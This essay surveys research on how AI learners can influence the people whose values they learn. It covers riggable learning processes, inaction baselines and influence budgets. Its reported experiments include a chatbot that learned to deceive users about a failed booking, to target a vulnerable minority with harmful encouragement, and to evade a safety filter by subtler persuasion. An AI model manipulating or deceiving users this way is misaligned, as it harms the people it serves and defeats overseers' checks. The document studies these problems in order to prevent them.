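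Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal learner with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove (Theorem 7) that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal learner sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling changes what the functions reward but keeps the rules by which the learner arrives at a particular function. A riggable learner may therefore behave well with its present goals, but this depends on which goals happen to be easy, and a designer who uses value learning because the goals are unknown can't check that.

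### The envelope

There is a general way to make a riggable process uninfluenceable, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope that contains a reward function. If the designer tells a machine to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the machine can't change its goal. If the instruction refers to the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the machine can write an easy reward function itself. If the instruction refers to what would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody turned the machine on, the machine can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

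The formal version picks a default policy d and asks, for each environment, what the original process would have learned if the learner had followed d:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | d, μ) × P(R | h, ρ), summed over all complete histories h

The result depends on the environment and on the default policy d, but not on what the learner actually does. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the second robot didn't need to visit her when it already knew what she would say. The method works for any learning process, though the quality of its answers depends on the default policy.

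*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this design and another called direct learning, in which the machine treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and uses what people tell it as evidence about that function. In its example, a machine starts with a reward for collecting rocks, although its user wants diamonds and will correct the mistake if the machine visits him. A standard machine changes its settings so that it gets a reward for both rocks and diamonds. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to him as soon as possible, then collects diamonds.

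Under certain assumptions, such a learner can gain nothing by affecting people's answers except more information about what they want. One assumption is that the answers matter to it only as evidence and do not change anything else it cares about. This is a much better incentive than the standard machine's, but a learner that values information may go too far to get it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a machine that forcefully interrogates its user. The machine would correctly learn what he really wants, but he could reasonably object to how it found out.

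A long comment below *Learning and manipulating learning* identifies another gap. Suppose a learner's reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles, and its learning process gives this function a probability of one whatever happens. No policy can change the goal, so the process is unriggable and even uninfluenceable. The learner still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes him smile, because the formal condition covers only how the reward function is chosen, not what it rewards.

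### Is there already an answer to find?

An uninfluenceable process needs a rule that assigns a reward function to each possible world, and somebody has to supply that rule. *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that observable facts don't establish preferences on their own. In its example, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can consult two guards, one who always lies and one who never does. If it immediately asks a guard at random and believes him, it will get the wrong goal half the time, but it still counts as properly learning because its goal depends on a fact about the guard.

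The more sensible plan of working out which guard is honest, and then believing him, doesn't meet the formal condition. If the AI suspects that the honest guard will say "cake" and would find death easier to provide, it can avoid becoming sure who is honest, or force him to change his answer first. So a foolish way of learning can meet the condition while a careful one fails it. The condition tests whether the learner can steer the learning process, so the designer still has to make sure that the process leads to a good result.

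Armstrong's forum post *Learning values, or defining them?* questions whether there is always something for the learner to find. He compares two questions. One is whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has searched thoroughly enough to be certain, but the teapot is either there or it isn't. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Argentina went through after the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand. Everyone knows the relevant facts, but the answer still depends on whether winning means the official result or a result within the rules.

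Researchers often write as though a person has a true reward function R, and present a procedure P for finding it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases they have really proposed P as a definition of the person's values. When P gives odd results, someone who believes in R will try to make P converge on it better, while someone who sees P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. Armstrong argues that even if R exists, nobody has defined it satisfactorily, which makes it hard to improve how well P finds it.

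Some preferences do seem to be like the teapot, such as a driver's 20-year hatred of traffic lights. The argument is stronger for matters that people have hardly considered. In an American survey from around 1950, only 36 per cent of people agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. Among people who were first asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, the figure was 73 per cent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the order of the questions decided the answer for at least 37 people in every 100.

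A learner that chooses the order of the questions can influence the answer, like the child who knows that the parents disagree. A designer can prevent this by always asking about American journalists first. What a person would say in that order is a fact about her before anybody asks, so a process that learns it can be uninfluenceable. But a process that always uses the opposite order can be uninfluenceable too, and for many people it will reach the opposite conclusion. The formal condition stops the learner from choosing the answer but gives no reason to prefer either order, so for people with unsettled views, the designer chooses the answer by choosing the order.

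Armstrong has argued that this creates a dilemma. If passing circumstances settle people's values, a sufficiently capable machine can shape those values by arranging the circumstances. If the machine may not rely on processes that depend on such circumstances, many values stay undefined and the machine has no clear objective to maximise. It could accurately record that someone has no settled view, but it would still need a rule for acting on her behalf, and choosing that rule involves a judgement about what matters.

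Recent work accepts much of this argument but still assumes a hidden answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people construct preferences as they interact with a shopping assistant, and that the assistant should help them do this instead of just asking what they want. But its formal model assumes each user has a target item in mind, whose features determine her preferences. This is reasonable for hiking boots, if the user mostly needs to learn which features suit the walks she has planned. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) allows larger changes, and would limit how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs. But the system still estimates a person's true well-being, which it can't observe directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still learning how to act well, and assume a single underlying reward function guides them throughout. In their model, someone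 can get better at pursuing her goals but can't work out what those goals are.

### Defining the question and correcting the answer

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who tells a machine to learn by asking a parent must first define "asking" and "parent", but they leave this problem outside the scope of their paper. In the grid, asking means entering a square. Outside the grid, the designer would have to decide whether asking includes leading questions, questions put to someone half asleep, or questions that follow an hour of argument. If the definition is loose, the learner can choose among these to steer the answer. To make it tight, the designer has to decide in advance which circumstances bring out what a person really thinks, and the survey suggests that for some questions none do.

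Their other main caveat is that they think a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the learner's actions affect what people notice and when they complain, and therefore how they change its goal. An uninfluenceable process avoids this only if its designers settle a great deal rigorously beforehand. Yet one of the main reasons for learning online is that people can correct a faulty goal while the learner is in use. Suppose the driver only liked the river road for its bakery. If she can tell the learner this, a learner that finds the river road easy to plan for has a reason to keep her from bringing it up. If she can't, her route will depend on how well the designers anticipated preferences like this one. As a compromise, Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a process that is "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change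 while it runs.

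## Measuring influence against a world without the learner

A learner that cannot influence its own conclusions may still change the person it learns about. One way to find out is to compare her with the person she would have become without the learner, and count any difference as interference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalize this comparison and test what happens when designers build systems around it.

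### Reward functions that change

Most formal models of value learning assume that a person's reward function stays fixed, but Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, includes the possible states of the world, the AI's possible actions and the person's possible cognitive states, written θ (theta). A cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects how she scores events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.

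A person has a separate reward function for each cognitive state, and each function scores every possible step, including steps that happen while she is in another state. She can therefore have one view when sober and another when drunk about what a friend should do for her while she is drunk.

The baseline is an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The course that the person's reward function takes under this policy is its natural reward evolution. Chance may play a part, so this is a probability distribution over possible courses. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

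P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_(H−1) | inaction)

H is the horizon, the number of steps the AI plans for. An objective creates an incentive for influence if all of its optimal policies change the distribution.

The definition counts a change in timing alone as influence. If the driver would have come to like the river road in June, and a tip from her app leads her to like it in May, the app has influenced her even though she ends up with the same tastes. But the definition can also miss influence, because it compares only probabilities. Suppose that without the app she is equally likely to come to prefer either road, depending on which she tries first. If the app tosses a coin to choose which road she tries first, both probabilities are still one half, so by the definition it has not influenced her, even though it determined which road she came to prefer.

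### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it to him turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the AI's actions very differently in the two states:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob after exposure | −100 | +100 |

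No single policy is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which scores each step according to Bob's state at that step. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first exposure scores −100 and every later one scores +100. Over H steps, constant exposure scores a total of 100 × (H − 2), while constant inaction scores 10 × H.

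| Steps planned for | Total from doing nothing | Total from constant exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An AI that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone. An AI that plans three or more steps ahead immediately turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way. The original Bob would have scored ten steps of this at −1,000.

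Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple worlds in which a person can change once and never change back. If the highest average reward available after the change is greater than the highest available without it, then maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always involves changing the person. The higher reward after the change eventually makes up for any reward lost at first.

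Keeping the AI short-sighted prevents some kinds of influence but can make others worse. An AI can't learn a ten-step campaign of persuasion if it trains on five-step episodes, and it won't accept a lower reward at first if there is no time to make up the loss. But some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces trust later, so in the paper's model a recommender that looks only one step ahead always shows it, while one that looks further ahead has a reason not to. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon might make it worthwhile for a recommender to encourage addictive habits, which take more than one step to form.

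Sometimes only medium-length planning horizons are dangerous. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 at every step. Influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is the better choice only if the AI plans for between 6 and 15 steps. In another constructed case, influence is best for odd horizons and inaction for even ones. Carroll and colleagues don't expect to see such perverse cases in practice, but a developer can't assume that lengthening or shortening the horizon will change the incentive in a predictable direction.

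It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the viewer would keep watching in that session. It made one choice at a time, but the right prediction depended on what it would show next. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system ends up behaving like one that plans for the whole session if developers keep retraining it on its own results and its predictions are accurate enough.

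Another problem with adding up real-time rewards is that it compares scores given by different versions of a person. Suppose someone in her original state gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and in her changed state gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both versions would rather the AI left her alone. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The AI therefore changes her against the wishes of both versions, because the changed one gives higher scores to both options. A defender of the objective could say that she really is happier in the changed state. She may be, but this defense requires the learning method to put the two versions' scores on the same scale.

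These objectives resemble ones already in use. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to maximising real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Ordinary training from human comparisons is closer to maximising final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it and may have been flattered or misled by it. Under a final-reward objective, even an AI that plans only one step ahead would choose to expose Bob, because the exposed Bob gives the exposure 100 and the natural Bob gives inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues warn that matching these objectives to existing training methods depends on many simplifications.

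### Building the baseline into the objective

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Four of them try to protect the person from influence by relying on the way she is at the start or would be without the AI:

- Initial reward scores every step by the reward function she has at the start.
- Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the reward functions she would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing.
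- Constrained real-time reward uses her current scores, but allows only policies that leave her natural reward evolution unchanged.
- Unambiguous desirability allows only policies that every version of her that the AI could bring about rates at least as highly as inaction.

Two more of the paper's characters, Derek and Charlie, show how these differ. Bob's case alone doesn't, since none of them interferes with him if he starts in his natural state. Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, and an AI could raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration.

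| Objective | Bob | Derek | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Shows him conspiracy content | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Initial reward | Does nothing | Makes him a poet | Makes him anxious |
| Natural-shifts reward | Does nothing | Makes him a poet | Makes him anxious |
| Constrained real-time reward | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Unambiguous desirability | Does nothing | Does nothing | Makes him anxious |

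An AI serving someone's initial reward function may still change her, even though the change can't affect the scores, because the events she initially wants may change her. Derek initially rates a life of poetry highly, so the AI pushes him into it and keeps him there, even though he scores each step at −10 once he is a poet. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective would have made the AI keep showing him conspiracies and draw him back in whenever he began to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Updating the reward function every year might not help, because after a year of watching conspiracy videos, Bob may ask for more.

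Scoring by natural shifts allows for how people would change without the AI. If a teenager would have outgrown a taste for fast cars, the AI doesn't serve that taste when she is 40. But the baseline only supplies the scores, and the AI can still move her away from the person she would have become. Derek would have stayed an ambitious non-poet without the AI, but the ambitious non-poet's scores favour poetry, so the assistant still makes him a poet. The natural shift may also be a bad one. If Bob's brother-in-law would have talked him into the same conspiracies by Christmas, the AI would from then on serve the values of a conspiracy theorist.

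Constrained real-time reward forbids influence directly, so the AI can do very little. In most of the paper's examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under the constraint. Because cognitive states include beliefs, an app that tells the driver about a flood may change how she scores the two roads, which may count as influencing her. A tutor or a therapy chatbot would be pointless under this rule, since people use both in order to change.

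Unambiguous desirability permits some change. For every cognitive state θ that the AI could bring about, the policy must satisfy:

expected total under R_θ, following π ≥ expected total under R_θ, doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues add that the AI should reject a passing policy if another passing policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none. As an example of a good result, they describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who cooks and the Taylor who teaches disagree about which career is best, but all three prefer either career to staying stuck, so the AI may encourage one.

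The rule forbids any action that some version of the person would object to, counting every version the system could create, even those that would exist only if it manipulated her. Suppose Bob would enjoy a short course on checking sources, but would hate it if he became a conspiracy theorist. The AI may not offer the course, even though Bob will never become a conspiracy theorist if the AI behaves well. A more persuasive system can create more versions of Bob, so the rule forbids it more actions. The rule therefore makes more capable systems less useful, though the added restriction might otherwise be a welcome safeguard.

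Charlie's case shows that the rule can also be too lax. If the AI frightens him into aiming for three units a day, he drinks two. Every possible Charlie, whether he aims for two, three or four, thinks two units better than one, so the policy passes. But the frightened Charlie worries about falling short of three and scores his situation at −5, while a Charlie whom nobody frightened scores his at −1. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess. The rule overlooks the harm because the reward functions score what happens in the world and what the AI does, but cannot directly score the change from one reward function to another, so they leave out whether any Charlie minds being made anxious. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people could score such changes.

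Even then, the baseline would not determine which changes are acceptable. The paper gives another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is scrolling on the couch, tired, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. If it does, she works out, feels energetic and is glad of it, and from then on she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but keep the conspiracy videos from Bob, although the two departures from inaction are mathematically identical. Any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so a standard for good influence has to draw on something besides the numbers.

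### Which absent learner?

All these objectives except initial reward try to exclude influence by assuming, or comparing with, a policy of doing nothing or at least a natural course of events. Judging that initial reward has changed Derek also requires that comparison. In Bob's example, the policy is easy to describe and returns him to his natural state in one step. For a real system, "doing nothing" could mean several different things.

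The driver whose dashboard app recommends the river road takes it on 80 per cent of mornings. If the developers had never built the app, she would take the road on 60 per cent. If the app were installed but silent, and she knew it was recording her, she might take the road on 65 per cent, because being watched affects her driving. If somebody switched the app off this morning after five years of use, she might continue at 75 per cent out of habit. The app's influence is therefore 20, 15 or 5 percentage points, depending on which of these cases counts as its absence.

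The silent but announced app is a poor baseline for judging observation because it includes her reaction to being watched in her natural behaviour. By this standard, a camera she knows about would have no influence on her. Leaving the app installed without telling her avoids that problem, but it means comparing open observation with secret observation. An app that was never built is the closest match to a world without the learner, but it is also the hardest baseline to reconstruct, because in five years without the app she might have learned the back streets, changed jobs or bought a different house.

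Switching off is the only one of these that a developer can carry out today, but switching off a system that people rely on also influences them. The driver may no longer remember how to get around the town without directions. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every night for a year may be more upset by its silence than by anything it would have said. Inaction could instead mean that the system carries on as before, so the app keeps recommending the river road. That would protect people from sudden withdrawal, but continuing whatever the system did last year would then count as having no influence this year.

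A recommender has to show something, so even on its first day there is no inaction to compare it with. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks items by votes would show it by default, though they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify particular content have the same difficulty. They most often compare an algorithm with a reverse chronological feed, but Carroll and colleagues list others who compare it with a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all.

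The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose political posts make up 30 per cent of what a woman reads under a site's algorithm. Her friends post a lot about politics, so the share would be 40 per cent if the site showed posts in chronological order. It would be 15 per cent if the site picked posts at random, and politics would make up 10 per cent of her reading if she had no account. The algorithm therefore reduces her exposure to politics by 10 percentage points compared with chronological order, but increases it by 15 compared with random selection and by 20 compared with having no account. Each figure is correct for its baseline, and the site's owner, a regulator and the woman may each prefer a different one.

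It may also be impossible to remove the learner from one person's life while it remains in everyone else's. If all her neighbours use the driver's app, they crowd the river road whether or not she has it, and they tell her about the view. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected members of a network, and cooperation increased overall. When a system affects someone through other people, switching it off for that person alone gives a misleading picture of a world without it.

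Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, extends this objection to a society run with advanced AI, where he argues that the required comparison is with a world nobody can imagine. This seems right for comparisons across decades. If AI systems had taken part in people's schooling, work, medicine and government for 30 years, removing them would change who met whom, and many of the people whose values were in question would never have been born. There would be no fact about what those people would have wanted without AI. A reasonable comparison may still be possible for one app over one month. Unfortunately, the baseline becomes less useful as systems become more important, and important systems are the ones whose influence people most want to limit.

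Carroll and colleagues accept that a real inaction policy is hard to define. They think the concept still helps with theoretical analysis, and that developers should be especially cautious about influence in settings where nobody can say what inaction would be. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't give developers a way to measure influence.

### When the comparison should begin

After deciding what the learner's absence means, a designer must also decide when it begins. Researchers faced this problem when trying to stop robots from causing unwanted side effects, such as broken furniture. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2019), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, compares three baselines. The first is the state of the world when the robot started. The second is the state the world would now be in if the robot had done nothing since then. The third, called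 the stepwise baseline, is the state that would follow if the robot had acted as it did until a moment ago and then done nothing.

These give very different results for people. Suppose the driver's liking for the river road was 10 when the app arrived and is 20 after 300 mornings. Without the app, it would have reached 14 because the council planted trees. Suppose also that each morning's recommendation adds the same small, lasting amount to her liking.

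| Baseline | Comparison | Influence found |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Her liking on the day the app arrived | 10 |
| Inaction | Her liking if the app had never recommended anything | 6 |
| Stepwise | Her liking if the app had said nothing this morning | 0.02 |

The starting-state baseline counts the trees' effect on her as the app's influence. Worse, the rule can cause the interference it is meant to prevent. An app that loses points for every departure from the starting state has a reason to keep her as she was, for example by sending her along the main road so that she never sees the trees.

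The inaction baseline handles the trees correctly but can encourage a system to undo its good work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot can collect the reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A tutoring system under the same rule could earn its reward when a pupil passes an examination, then reduce its penalty by confusing him until he knew no more than he would have without it.

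The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, since the vase is already safe and putting it back would be a new change. It also avoids reconstructing 300 mornings. But each new baseline includes everything the app has already done. If the developers allow up to 0.05 units of influence at any step, the app can stay within the limit every morning and still move her by 6 units. Adding up the daily amounts would catch this, but it would also penalize the app for correcting its mistakes. If the app has persuaded her into a preference that she regrets, each step it takes to help her out of it adds to the total, while leaving her as she is adds nothing.

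The inaction baseline gives the better incentive if the learner should repair its mistakes, because moving the person back towards her natural course reduces the measured influence. The stepwise baseline is better for a learner that should leave its useful effects in place. Designers want a learner that does both, but they would have to tell it which of its past effects were mistakes.

### People who are still changing by themselves

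The trees were an outside cause, but people would also change even if the town stayed the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film fan who is still learning what she likes. She tries several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers best.

How much a watcher can learn about a person depends on how that person explores. Suppose the watcher can assume only that her average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the watcher can then learn which option is best by guessing that it is the one she chose last time. In general, it can't learn how much she likes the other options. If she takes the river road every day, her choices are perfect whether she loves it and hates the main road or is indifferent between them, so the watcher can't tell which is true.

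The watcher does better if the person chooses noisily and her own estimates of the rewards approach the truth. It can then use the simple method of inferring rewards from how often she picks each option, and its average error shrinks over time. The remaining error comes partly from the limited number of choices and partly from her early mistakes.

Suppose the driver has just moved to town. For the first 50 mornings she knows nothing about the roads and takes each one half the time. After that she knows what she likes and takes the river road on 90 per cent of mornings, so with β at 1 the true difference in reward is ln(90/10), or 2.20. After 100 mornings she has taken the river road 70 times and the main road 30 times, which implies a difference of only 0.85. After 1,000 mornings the counts are 880 and 120, and the estimate has risen to 1.99 because the first 50 mornings are now a much smaller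 share of the record.

Suppose the app was installed on the 51st morning. If we compared her behaviour before and after, we would attribute the whole rise from 50 to 90 per cent to the app, which may have done nothing. If the app told her about the view on her first day with it, it may only have sped up a discovery she would have made within the week. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence for as long as the two courses differed, though she would seem to have little reason to object.

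The two papers also describe her first 50 mornings differently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe her as having one set of values and learning how to satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function at a given time as whatever the best available learning method would infer about her at that time. If that method couldn't separate her beliefs from her tastes, her reward function would count as having changed. It might also count as changing every morning at breakfast, when she stops wanting food because she has eaten. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call this a change in what she values, but they doubt that any method can separate out all such factors. The natural course against which they measure influence therefore depends partly on how good the learning method is.

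Over longer periods, people's values would change even without the learner. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, that older people increasingly care about emotionally valuable relationships, and that values differ between generations depending on the conditions in which people grew up. Someone who used a companion app from age 15 to 25 would go through some of the largest changes of her life during that time. Comparing her with her younger self would not, alone, show how much the app contributed to those changes.

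### Estimating the baseline in practice

The most reliable way to separate a system's influence from natural change is to give the system to some people at random and withhold it from others. Trees, age and curiosity affect both groups equally if the groups are similar at the start. This method gives an average rather than a baseline for any particular driver, and it works badly when people influence each other. It also shows a system's effects only after people have been exposed to it.

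Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tried to predict those effects in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They used records of people's past interactions with recommenders to train a model of how users' preferences respond to what they see, then used it to predict how preferences would shift under a recommender not yet deployed. The model had to infer preferences from users' choices, under the usual assumption that people choose noisily. The researchers used random recommendations to represent the natural course of events. They then penalised recommenders for moving users' preferences too far from the shifts the researchers considered safe.

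In simulation, the model predicted preferences well, and the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour while still keeping users engaged. But the researchers wrote the rules by which their simulated users changed, so they could check each prediction against the right answer, which nobody has for real users. The model can also learn only from what earlier recommenders showed people. Carroll and colleagues note that this general approach needs records from a wide enough variety of people and situations, and must assume that people in the same cognitive state change in the same way. If every user in the records has spent years with a recommender, the records contain little about how people develop without one. A stream of random videos is a convenient substitute for life without a recommender, but few people would call it natural.

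The penalty in that study lets the recommender depart somewhat from the baseline, whereas a rule that forbids all influence would leave it almost unable to act. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a limit on shifts, or an influence budget, that would do the same. The driver's app might be allowed to change her share of trips on the river road by up to 5 percentage points a year. It could tell her about floods and suggest a new road, but it couldn't transform her habits within a few months.

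A budget can work despite small errors in the baseline, but not large ones. In the example above, the app's influence was 5 points if its absence meant switching it off this morning and 20 if it meant never building it, so the same app would be either just within its budget or at four times its limit. The budget's period also matters. An allowance of 5 points a year that resets each January could add up to 50 points in ten years, and so could ten different apps in one year, with each staying within its limit.

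Designers would also have to decide what to count. *Constructive Alignment* treats short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values as separate layers of preference. An advertisement that makes someone hungry may greatly change her immediate wants, but only until the evening, while a slight change in whether she thinks of herself as religious might alter the next 40 years. If a single budget covered both, designers would have to decide how much a change in appetite counts relative to a change in religious identity. A separate budget for each layer avoids that comparison, but the learner would then need to know which layer it was affecting, and it can see only which road she takes.

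## Influence with and without an aim

Baselines and budgets count all of a learner's influence. A rival proposal counts influence as interference only if changing the person raises the learner's score on the objective it is trained on. On this view, if the driver comes to love the river because her app kept sending her past it, the app has interfered with her only if her new taste raised its score. This fits people's tendency to blame someone who set out to change them more than someone who did so by accident. The proposal also seems easier to apply, because a designer can examine the objective before anyone uses the system, without imagining the driver's life in a town without the app.

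### How an incentive arises

If developers judge a recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve either by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, regard changing the users as a form of cheating, because the system alters the task instead of solving it. The developers didn't intend to create the incentive to change users, but they did so by asking for accuracy without specifying how the system should achieve it.

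An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns until a small change in the training method makes it do so. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs half a point immediately and adds a full point to the reward on the next turn. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a turn, while one that always defects averages minus half a point. The researchers trained the program to maximise only the current turn's reward, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

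They then added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and the method regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and multiplied. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, even though the reward was unchanged and each copy still learned only from the current turn. In a further test without a population, a program trained by a standard trial-and-error method with the same short-sighted goal still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Training a system to be short-sighted therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way.

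In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner and also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers assumed that seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic, so the simulation is evidence about training methods, not about real readers. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that companies may do by hand what population-based training does automatically, by repeatedly retraining a recommender and keeping the versions that make the most money.

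### Users who become easier to please

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that shows someone 30 political posts in a row and earns a point for each click. Every post comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Each post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on her own side's posts, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

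If the recommender shows this user only left-wing posts and her tastes don't change, it will get 12 clicks on average. If it shows her ten right-wing posts first, it will get an average of one click from them, but it will get more clicks overall if she then clicks on more than 55 per cent of the 20 left-wing posts that follow. The trained recommender used a similar strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify which side the user was on, then showed her mainly the opposing side's posts in the second quarter and her own side's in the second half. It did the same with right-wing users, with the sides reversed. It mostly showed the centrist user what he already liked, since it had no way to polarise him in this simulation.

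Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck to whichever source had done best. This harmless policy earned about as much reward as the polarising strategy, but repeated training runs kept producing the polarising one.

They define a recommender as exploiting its influence if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition also relies on a hypothetical world, but it compares two trained systems instead of two lives, and in a simulation researchers can train both. Making the learning process uninfluenceable would not have helped, because the recommender's goal of collecting clicks was already fixed.

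Williams, Carroll and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chatbot model, and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative ratings from users played by another language model. In one setting, users treated the chatbot as a therapist and rated it higher when it encouraged a habit such as drug use. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

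Williams and colleagues then changed the users so that only 2 per cent of them rewarded bad advice and the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2 per cent from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the chatbot also learned to target them when the researchers removed the hint. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would see one with such a user on average, and would see none about 36 per cent of the time. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this chatbot scored no worse than it had before training.

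The researchers also tried using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training on the rest. In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. With the filter, it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter removed one way of pleasing users but left the incentive to please them, and the chatbot found another way that was harder to detect.

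The users in these experiments were simulated. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the harmful behaviour did not require a long planning horizon. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can only learn tricks that work on most people.

Later evidence suggests that training for approval is only part of the explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 openly available models, including versions saved at different stages of training. Every base model, meaning one that has only learned to continue text, already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. Base models rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected, whereas every model with further training did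 so. The deference must have come from something other than training for approval, perhaps from imitating human writing. Giving in to objections may well come from training for approval, but developers also train models on examples of good answers during that further training, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

### Scoring the learner as if one path did not exist

If the incentive is the problem, designers could try to remove it and otherwise let the learner get on with its work. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this for parts of the world that they call delicate. It is hard to specify what these parts should be like, and deliberate action can easily damage them. A person's preferences and political beliefs are examples. The method has five steps:

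1. The designer separates the delicate part, Z, from everything else. For the driver's app, Z could be her taste in roads.
2. The designer draws the causal paths from the learner's actions to its score and marks those that pass through Z.
3. The designer chooses a default action, such as recommending nothing, and estimates how Z would develop if the learner took it.
4. The training method scores each possible action as if Z had developed in that default way, while letting everything else respond to the action itself.
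5. The learner takes the action with the highest score in the real world, where the path through Z still exists.

An ordinary learner chooses the action a that maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], where U is its total reward and Z_a is the delicate part as it develops after that action. The path-specific learner maximises E[U(a, Z_d)], where d is the default action.

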